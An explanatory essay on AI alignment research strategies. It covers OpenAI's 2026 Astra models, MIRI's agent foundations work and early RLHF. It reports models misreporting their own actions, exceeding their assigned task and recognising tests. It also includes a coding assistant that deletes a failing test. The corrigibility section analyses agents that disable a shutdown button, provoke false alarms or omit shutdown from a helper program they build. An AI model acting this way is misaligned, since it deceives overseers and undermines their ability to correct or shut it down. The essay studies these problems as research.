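# Research strategies for changing how advanced AI is built, and how to choose between them

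## How advanced AI is built today, and what research could change

The most capable AI systems of 2026, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network does well on an enormous supply of text and practice tasks. The developers then test the network to find out what it can do and how it behaves.

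The current *paradigm* of AI, the field's shared method for building systems, is to train large networks on data and then by reinforcement, which rewards attempts that succeed. In an earlier paradigm, the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers wrote rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", and when a program gave bad advice, someone could look up the rule responsible. A trained network has no such list, which worries people who work on *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding assistant that fixes a bug but also quietly deletes a test that kept failing is badly aligned, even though it has the skill to do the work.

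Some researchers want to keep the current paradigm and make it safer. Others want to replace it, or think nobody should build very powerful systems until the underlying mathematics exists. They disagree mostly about what goes wrong, and at which stage, when a developer makes a model today.

### From data to a finished model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish an outline of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Sources include the open web, material from partners, some conversations with users of ChatGPT and of the coding tool Codex, samples of office work that professionals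 helped create, and text that OpenAI's earlier models generated. Training used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, according to an OpenAI vice president cited in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*.

*Pretraining* comes first. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The procedure checks which token in fact came next and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Over trillions of repetitions this drives down

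$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. It helps to have some chemistry if you must predict the next line of a chemistry paper, so knowledge and skill build up in the weights as a by-product. But only predictions enter the formula. Two very different settings of the weights that predict equally well get the same score, even if one of them would behave far worse in a situation that the data never covered.

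*Post-training* turns this text predictor into a product. Developers train the network further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. They also train it to refuse certain requests. OpenAI counts such refusals as one layer of its protection against cyber abuse.

Much of post-training is now *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program. A grader (a person, an automatic check or another model) scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. OpenAI writes in its system cards, the safety reports published with its models, that the models learn this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Here too, the developers specify a score but not how to reach it, so the procedure also reinforces methods that nobody intended if they score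 well.

The next step is *evaluation*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use a new model. It also ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When results are disappointing, developers change the data or the grading and try again, not necessarily from scratch. OpenAI's training summary covers GPT-6 Astra and every later release in its line, which suggests the company plans to reuse the expensive first stage.

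### Where knowledge of the model runs out

Developers can forecast part of the outcome of training. Scaling curves, which plot prediction error against the amount of data and computation, let them estimate how well a network will predict before they train it. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what a trained network computes internally), calls the rest of the outcome "a mystery" in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, and calls the present method "guess-and-check".

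Goodfire sells an alternative to the current training method, so it has reason to emphasize that method's flaws, but its example is hard to dispute. A network trained on correct arithmetic written in a pirate's voice gets better at arithmetic and also becomes more likely to talk like a pirate. When Goodfire broke one such weight update into its parts, it also found smaller shifts towards encouraging language and towards sentences that open with "So". Whoever chose the text wanted the arithmetic, but nobody can list everything else a model picks up from trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of the training material comes from the model's own actions and nobody can read it beforehand.

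The gap in developers' understanding therefore begins at the weight update. They know the data, the score and the exact final weights, but they cannot work out from those weights what the model will do or why.

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September it said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its own actions and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the same model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. One possible explanation is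 that rewards for finishing hard tasks also rewarded finishing them without permission, but this is a guess, and neither article reports a diagnosis from OpenAI.

It is fair to call this a success for testing, since OpenAI found the problem before any customer did. Establishing that a problem has gone away is harder. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Those signs weaken the other results, because good behaviour in a test is poor evidence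 about behaviour elsewhere if the model can tell the two apart. A developer who sees only behaviour has trouble finding out whether a model scored well because it recognised the test.

Results also depend on who designs the test. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than Sol at respecting security boundaries, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, as Mint reports. Both findings can be true because the tasks differed. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, warns that simple choices in experimental design can change what an evaluation finds about a system's values. It defines alignment in terms of behaviour, goals and values. Behaviour is the part that developers can measure, and the paper notes that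 the emphasis at present tends to fall on it.

### What safety costs, and what it gives away

A developer who chooses a safer method usually accepts some extra cost or lost performance, called the *alignment tax*. For example, OpenAI monitors every session in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools for a customer, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". Going without GPT-6.1 Astra in October was another alignment tax for the company. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

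Safety research can also make AI more powerful, and the extent to which it does is called its *capabilities externality*. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to choose what a network learns from each piece of training data, and expects that networks would then need fewer examples to learn a skill. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt the method, and the alignment tax might fall below zero. But developers, including ones who care only about speed, would also build stronger systems sooner.

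How much time researchers have depends on *timelines*, estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds human experts. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fast Company Middle East. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Someone who believes Brockman has little use for a theory that needs another fifteen years of work, but the same theory may be the best choice for someone who thinks human experts will keep their lead until 2050.

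### How research changes what developers do

A research project's *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which it is supposed to affect developers. Research can affect developers by four main routes, which require very different things of them.

The easiest way for research to change how AI is built is for developers to adopt a tool without changing the rest of their process. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, small programs that read a network's internal activity as it runs, to detect cyber abuse. OpenAI could do this without rethinking how to train a model. The approach is limited because a tool added to a trained network does not change what the network has learned.

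A different design can replace the current one, as has happened before. The transformer, the type of network in nearly all of today's language models, appeared in 2017 and replaced the older recurrent networks within a few years because it trained faster and performed better. A design whose main attraction is safety would have to be adopted for other reasons, or be good enough at ordinary work that the difference doesn't matter.

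Theory can rule designs in or out. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy communication channel has a maximum rate for reliable transmission. Engineers then knew that no code could beat this limit, and that codes approaching it existed and were worth looking for. A comparable theorem about AI might show that a given kind of training cannot exclude some dangerous outcome, whatever data is used. The theorem would have to apply to the networks companies actually train, and most candidates are difficult to apply to those networks.

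Finally, the field's standards can change, so that developers must do something they once considered optional. The training summary for GPT-6 Astra exists because a law requires it. Other standards are voluntary so far. For example, OpenAI (2026) keeps a public change log for the model's system card, which records that the company updated some of the alignment evaluations after release. Song and colleagues hope that competing companies will share thresholds for unacceptable risk, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. Standards can lead developers to adopt safety measures they would never have chosen themselves, but a workable measure usually has to exist first.

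The main research strategies rely on these routes in different proportions.

| Strategy | What its researchers try to do | Main route to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Work out mathematically what goals, beliefs and decisions are for any agent, however people build it | Theory |
| Prosaic alignment | Assume that advanced AI will come from methods much like today's, and make those methods safer | Tools, then standards |
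| Interpretability | Find out what a trained network computes internally, so that people can check it | Tools and standards |
| Interpretability during training | See what each piece of data would teach a network, and choose what it keeps | Tools, possibly a new design |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | Build systems that carry a proof of some safety property, or that have no goals of their own | Replacement |
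| Mathematics for trained networks | Predict from the data and the training procedure what a network will learn | Theory, then tools |

The boundaries are loose. Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, has hoped it would lead to "deliberate design", in which people build models from an understanding of why they work instead of by trial and error. Interpretability would then be a way to replace the current paradigm, which is much more ambitious than building a better detector for misuse.

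### Four questions for any ranking

Anyone who ranks these strategies has to answer four questions about each. Would it work, including on models more capable than any that researchers can test now? Would it be ready in time? Would developers adopt it, given the alignment tax? And would it happen even without the additional researcher or grant?

A project's overall chance of success is roughly the product of its chances of working, being ready in time and being adopted. In an invented example, a monitoring tool has a 60% chance of working, an 80% chance of being ready in time if it works, and an 80% chance of adoption after that, or 38% overall. A mathematical theory has chances of 10%, 30% and 50%, or 1.5% overall. The tool is about 25 times more likely to succeed. But if companies would build the tool themselves in nine cases out of ten, and nobody else is working on the theory, an extra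 researcher adds about 4 percentage points through the tool and 1.5 through the theory. The theory is then the better choice if it would prevent much more harm.

The four answers also depend on each other. Readiness depends on how much of the research AI systems can do themselves, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as thezvi notes. AI systems can give the same help to people who make models more powerful. Developers would most readily adopt cheap, commercially useful methods, but they have the most reason to pay for those themselves, so the methods most likely to be adopted tend to be the ones that would have been developed anyway.

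## Working out the mathematics first, 2000 to 2020

Theory is the oldest of these strategies, and for most of its history it was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to build a smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided this was completely wrong, because an AI can be very good at reaching a goal that nobody would want it to have. The institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, now known as alignment. It spent several years building a community around it, and from 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of goals, beliefs and decisions.

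MIRI's researchers were not designing an AI during those years because they thought nobody understood agents well enough to design one that would reliably do what its makers wanted. They also thought that more engineering would not provide that understanding.

### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for this order of work is *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that MIRI published on its website. It is set in a world where engineers have learned to build aeroplanes and simple rockets by trial and error, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", talks with Alfonso, who cannot see what her mathematics has to do with rockets.

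Alfonso first guesses that Beth worries about high winds, or about villains getting hold of a rocket. She answers that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon, so it makes no difference who launches it. Likewise, a careful AI company and a reckless one would be in the same position if neither could give a system the goal it intends.

He then suggests pointing the rocket at the Moon and letting the pilot correct the course on the way. Beth suspects that steering fins stop working once the rocket gets high enough. The fins correspond roughly to the corrections developers make when they see a model misbehave. Those corrections may fail on a system far more capable than the developers.

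Beth studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. She knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, but anyone who could plot a course there would find the cannonball problem easy, so it alarms her that nobody can solve it. She also studies how to add up ever smaller arrows, which is the beginning of calculus. An earlier version of the argument, the essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), compares this with MIRI's research on logical uncertainty, or doubt about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI was concerned that people without a theory of logical uncertainty cannot properly describe what an AI is doing, not that the AI would one day crash for lack of one.

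Alfonso's last complaint, that Beth wants mathematical certainty about a messy world, is mistaken. A proof that a rocket would reach the Moon in a vacuum guarantees nothing about a real launch, but engineers could add steering jets to such a design and have some chance of success. Beth puts the present chance at roughly zero. A precise plan also makes it possible to find mistakes, whereas a designer with a vague plan can answer every objection with "my rocket won't do that".

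This explains well why someone might study toy problems that resemble no real machine. It is a weaker argument for finishing the theory before anyone builds anything, because Alfonso's engineers could launch, miss and learn from the miss. MIRI ruled this out for AI on the grounds that the first serious failure of a very powerful system might be the last, but the dialogue contains no argument for that claim. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newton's mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient, and that many of the remaining problems were at least as hard. Readers of the dialogue also know that Newton's laws were there to be found, but nobody knows whether similar laws exist for agents.

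### What the agenda set out to solve

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, both at MIRI, wrote the technical research agenda that the institute published at the end of 2014. According to the summary in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, they believed that some theoretical research already possible at the time would make it easier to design aligned smarter-than-human systems later.

They chose problems by asking what people still couldn't do if the task were much easier. For example, suppose a programmer has a computer with unlimited power and wants it only to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program. It would need a definition of diamond that still makes sense if the computer discovers new physics, a way to predict a world that contains the computer itself, and a safeguard against raising its diamond count by editing the counter. The 2015 essay estimates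 that solving even this case would complete a large share of alignment research.

The agenda grouped the open problems under three aims. The first was for agents to reason and decide reliably, which requires theories of logical uncertainty, decision-making, and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. MIRI calls this last problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The second was for agents to tolerate errors, so that people can correct a flawed design. The third was for agents to learn what people value, because nobody can fully specify beneficial behaviour.

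*Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains what many of these problems have in common. Textbook theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game. The player sits outside the game, affects it only through the controls, could in principle know it completely, and never has to think about what they themselves are made of. A real AI is part of the world it acts on, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and its own parts can change or work against each other.

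MIRI published forecasts of its progress on these problems, which few research groups do. For 2016 it expected significant progress on value learning and error tolerance and little on Vingean reflection, but the opposite happened. In *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018), MIRI called these "multiple prediction failures" and warned that a later regrouping of the categories makes the forecasts look better than they were.

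### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

MIRI's strongest mathematical result concerns logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it already accepts. An ideal reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows every theorem, but real reasoners do not. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but computers have confirmed it up to about four quintillion, and most mathematicians believe it. A theory of logical uncertainty should explain what makes one degree of belief in the conjecture more reasonable than another.

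In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor answered with an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day, between $0 and $1, is the reasoner's degree of belief in the claim. A theorem prover runs alongside the market and slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

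Let $P_i(\varphi)$ be the price of claim $\varphi$ on day $i$, and $T_i(\varphi)$ the number of shares that some trader buys that day, negative if the trader sells. Let $W$ be any way of labelling claims true (1) or false (0) that does not contradict, by the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not", what the prover has established by day $n$. If $W$ is how things really are, the trader's total profit by day $n$ is

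$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\bigr).$$

The trader *exploits* the market if this profit, over all days and all such $W$, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can compute its order for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some power of $n$.

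Suppose shares in Goldbach's conjecture cost $0.90 and shares in its negation cost $0.30. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the trader will owe $1 and keep $0.20. Someone who repeats this every day makes unlimited money at no risk. A market that satisfies the criterion cannot keep offering such prices, so in the long run the probabilities it assigns to a claim and its negation must add up to 1, even without information about which is true.

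The criterion also requires prices to reflect patterns across claims. Consider the claims "digit number $10^n$ of π is a 7" for $n$ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has a definite answer, but an efficient trader soon cannot compute it. If the market prices each claim at $0.30, a trader can sell one share, wait until the prover settles the claim, and then sell a share of the next. After 1,000 sales the trader has collected $300. If the digits behave as though they were random, about 100 of them are sevens, so the trader has paid out about $100. The profit keeps growing, with only one bet open at a time. To prevent this, the price has to approach $0.10, the sensible degree of belief for someone who cannot compute the digit. If some fast program could predict the digits better, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect its predictions.

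The authors proved that an algorithm can compute prices that satisfy the criterion. The algorithm runs through a list of all efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and pools their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth is. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if each trader's order changes smoothly with the price. Without this condition, a trader who bought at any price below $0.50 and sold at $0.50 or above could make such prices impossible.

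As a result, if a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market learns to assign each one a probability near 1 by about the time it appears on the list, even when the proofs take far longer to find. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a claim, its probability ends up strictly between 0 and 1.

All of this holds only in the long run. A loss that stops at some finite amount does not count as exploitation, so the market could misprice Goldbach's conjecture for a billion days and still satisfy the criterion. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, so the theorem does not show how to align an AI system. MIRI hoped logical induction would become part of a theory of agents that reason about themselves and their successors. In 2020 Demski was still drawing on it for what he considered an important shift in how researchers think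 about rational belief.

### Why an agent resists its off switch

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, came out of the agenda's second aim, tolerance of errors. An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The authors studied the simplest case, a button that tells the agent to shut down. They wanted an agent that obeys the button, does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it, does not try to get it pressed, builds the same behaviour into any agent it creates, and otherwise does its normal work.

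It seems natural to give the agent two scoring rules, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down, and to let the button switch between them. In an invented example, an agent that runs a warehouse expects 100 points from normal work and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will press the button. It loses 1 point for any kind of tampering. The table shows the agent's expected score for three plans, depending on how many points the designers award for shutting down.

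| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Get someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | **99** | 9 |
| 100 | **100** | 99 | 99 |
| 150 | 110 | 99 | **149** |

The agent disables the button if shutdown earns it too few points, and provokes people into pressing the button if shutdown earns it too many. Only the shutdown reward in the middle row avoids both problems, and it stops working when circumstances change. For example, if the agent finds a way to earn 130 points from normal work, leaving the button alone is worth 124 points and disabling it is worth 129, so the agent disables it.

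Armstrong had proposed a way to keep the two sides balanced automatically, called *utility indifference*. The agent receives a compensation payment when someone presses the button. Write $U_N$ for its score from normal work, $U_S$ for its score from shutting down, and $E[\dots]$ for the average it expects if it takes action $a$. Its total score is then

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S + E[U_N \mid a, \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid a, \text{pressed}] & \text{if someone presses it.} \end{cases}$$

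The two shutdown terms cancel on average, so the agent's expected utility from action $a$ is $E[U_N \mid a, \text{not pressed}]$, however likely the button is to be pressed. The agent therefore gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely.

But this agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it writes a helper program to run a second warehouse, and making the helper obey the button would lower the agent's score by 1 point. The agent leaves that feature out. If someone presses the button and the helper keeps working, the compensation makes up for the shutdown points the agent loses, so the agent has no incentive to prevent this. For the same reason, it will not give up any points to keep its own button working.

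The formula can also reward a kind of self-deception. Suppose demand is equally likely to be strong, worth 130 points, or weak, worth 70. If the agent can arrange a false alarm that makes staff press the button whenever demand is weak, they will leave it unpressed only when demand is strong. The agent's expected score rises from 100 to nearly 130, though the warehouse does no better.

The paper examines several scoring rules, finds none that meets all the requirements, and describes the problem as wide open. It does not prove that no rule could work. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* was still listing new writing about the problems with one proposed fix. The analysis also assumes an agent that consistently maximises a fixed score. A network trained on text and practice tasks may not behave this way, so the paper is best read as a warning about what happens to the extent that a system does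 pursue a goal consistently. The warning is useful because the motive for disabling the button comes from maximising the score and does not require any wish to survive.

### The attempt at new foundations for AI

In 2017 MIRI began trying to build something. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, traced the new work to his own ideas and those of Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. The most ambitious part was a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align, that could replace gradient descent, the weight-adjusting procedure that trains today's networks. MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and ran experiments on particular alignment problems.

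Soares presented this as attacking the old problem from new angles, now with software and experiments. He called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Had the project worked, it could have replaced the paradigm itself, rather than only giving other people a theory to apply. MIRI also decided to keep new results private by default. An understanding of intelligence deep enough to align an AI could also help someone build a more powerful one, so success would also have done a lot to advance AI capabilities.

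In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on this work but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they thought the field was working to a deadline, which they would miss at their rate of progress.

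Lack of money is an unlikely explanation. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although part of that paid for moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year. Open Philanthropy had also looked closely at MIRI's research. Before a grant decision in 2016, it asked twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them outside experts, to assess three MIRI papers, according to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

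It is hard to say how much this failure should count against agent foundations. MIRI gave up an attempt to build on the theory, but some staff, including Soares, still had hope in the theory itself. Because the results were private, outsiders cannot judge which of his three explanations is right, or learn which approaches to avoid. Public theoretical work continued in the meantime. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. Instead of waiting for new foundations, Evan Hubinger at MIRI spent much of 2020 comparing eleven proposals, most of them in prosaic alignment, which keeps to methods like today's.

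The institute's leaders remained pessimistic about nearly all such proposals, and in the following years they found no research direction of their own they thought worth their full effort. The institute's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI still believed that theory must come first, but it had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

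### Whether intelligence has a tidy theory

Richard Ngo, who later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made the most influential objection to the whole approach in 2018. He thought that researchers in MIRI's circle assumed intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, a view he called "realism about rationality". He compared momentum, which physicists can define in one short equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is a central idea in biology, but no biologist can write a simple formula for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. Human minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to a human mind that anyone has built.

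Ngo later put the disagreement more precisely. Much of agent foundations studies an ideal reasoner and then works back towards real ones. He doubted that this ideal tells us much about the systems we should worry about, and he was not sure that it even makes sense. One animal can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" has no clear meaning, and perfect rationality may have none either.

Researchers sympathetic to MIRI replied that the comparison supports their side. Fitness is a messy concept, but it is part of the theory of evolution, and biologists were right to want that theory. They also pointed out that logical induction describes reasoners with limited computing time, not perfect ones. Sceptics answered that rough theories are hard for engineers to build on. A programmer can build a search engine without thinking about logic gates because the gates behave exactly as specified.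 A theory that is only approximately true supports conclusions about things close to it, but becomes unreliable when people build further ideas on it. Because a trained network is very different from an ideal agent, they argued, a theory of ideal agents would have to be very exact to be useful for understanding one.

I expect even a sceptic would grant that logical induction is some evidence for the defenders, because degrees of belief in unproved mathematics seemed messy until a short criterion covered much of the subject.

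 It leaves open whether goals have an equally short description, and goals matter more for alignment.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that alignment needs exact definitions whether or not they are easy to find. He considers the obvious plan of having people label an AI's actions as good or bad and training it to produce the good ones. People will sometimes label bad things as good, and the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere. These problems become serious only when something optimises hard, because Goodhart's law then applies: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a well-known story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced tiny, useless ones, then switched to huge, useless ones when planners began rewarding weight.

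Many people conclude that every measure fails under enough pressure. Wentworth disagrees, and his counterexample is a device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers might make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret inside, but this is not enough. Suppose the secret $X$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device leaks $Y = X^2$. The correlation is exactly zero, yet anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret. The designers should have looked at the mutual information,

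$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is about 0.92 bits here. When it is zero, the leak tells an eavesdropper nothing about the secret, however clever the eavesdropper is. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name", and he wants True Names for goals, optimisation and human values.

The example shows that some everyday ideas have definitions that hold up under pressure, but not that human values do. Wentworth adds "insofar as such a thing exists" when he mentions a True Name for human values. He also concedes that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Markets and reputations led to decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either, and people used a type of unbreakable code before anyone proved it secure. He answers that people also got markets and codes badly wrong many times, and that with a powerful AI they might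 not notice the mistake until it was too late.

The dispute has since shifted to whether researchers in the field can find out that they are wrong. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the work to early computer science, where Alan Turing described, without running experiments, what machines can compute. One commenter objects that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that a theory of agents should already explain something about humans and current AI models. Another notes that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that relativity and information theory owed a great deal to armchair reasoning. Readers also pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics and that his practical work on computers came afterwards.

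Cole Wyeth, a participant in the discussion, offered one of his own predictions as a test. He had predicted from theory that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at imitating an idealised predictor that favours simple patterns. He reported that they are, though he called the connection "very loose". Ngo wrote in the same discussion that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticised, and that even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics.

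Altair accepts that a theory of agents must eventually make testable predictions about real systems. After more than three years of work, he did not yet have a theory whose claims were strong enough to test, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

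## Making deep learning itself safer, 2016 to 2023

While MIRI worked on theory, other researchers began to treat safety as a problem in ordinary machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by poorly designed systems. One was side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody gave vases any weight in its score. Another was reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. Researchers could study both problems on existing systems.

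Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, made the general argument for this kind of work in November 2016. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to the introduction to a podcast interview by Daniel Filan (2021).

### The case for working on known methods

Christiano called an advanced AI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour and people could build it without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He had in mind something like the reinforcement learning of 2016 with far more computing power. He thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people would build such a system, and he thought aligning it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

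His example of what could go wrong was an automated company, trained by reinforcement to maximise profit. A weak version would make cheaper widgets. A much stronger one might also manipulate its customers and influence governments. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled its hardware and reward. Developers could agree to keep such systems weak, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

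Many people thought it was too early to work on this. Christiano replied that researchers could already write code that might become a superhuman reinforcement learner with enough hardware, but not code that would align it. He didn't expect the details they would learn along the way, such as the best shape for the network, to make that possible. Having to guess those details also slows research by only a limited amount. If the most likely design has a one-in-four chance of being the one that gets used, knowing the design in advance would make research at most four times faster.

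He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. If AI arrives early, it is also more likely to be built with known methods, since there would be little time to invent others. This part of the argument has held up well, as developers still train the leading models of 2026 with methods recognisable from 2016, though text prediction plays a larger part than Christiano had expected.

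MIRI's researchers thought that aligning a prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that infeasibility is very hard to show, because it means ruling out every solution anyone might think of. He also argued that a failed attempt at alignment would still be useful, since strong evidence of infeasibility might persuade AI researchers to build something else or to coordinate on slowing down.

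The two sides also had different standards for success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them. An imperfect method that gains time is worth a lot by his standard but not much by MIRI's.

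### Learning a score from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate, but a system may need thousands of hours of practice, too many for people to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to predict what a person would prefer and used it to do most of the scoring. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

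Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent practises, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward. In the second, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips from the practice and, for each pair, picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. The third process adjusts the second network, the *reward model*, to fit the person's choices so far.

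Write $\hat r$ for the reward that the model assigns to a single moment, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for its totals over two clips. The model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o^i_t, a^i_t),$$

where $o^i_t$ is what the agent observes in clip $i$ at time $t$ and $a^i_t$ is what it does. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 give the same answer, much as a gap in chess ratings predicts who will win. Training minimises the sum of $-\log \hat P$ over the choices people actually made. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even an easy comparison sometimes gets a careless answer.

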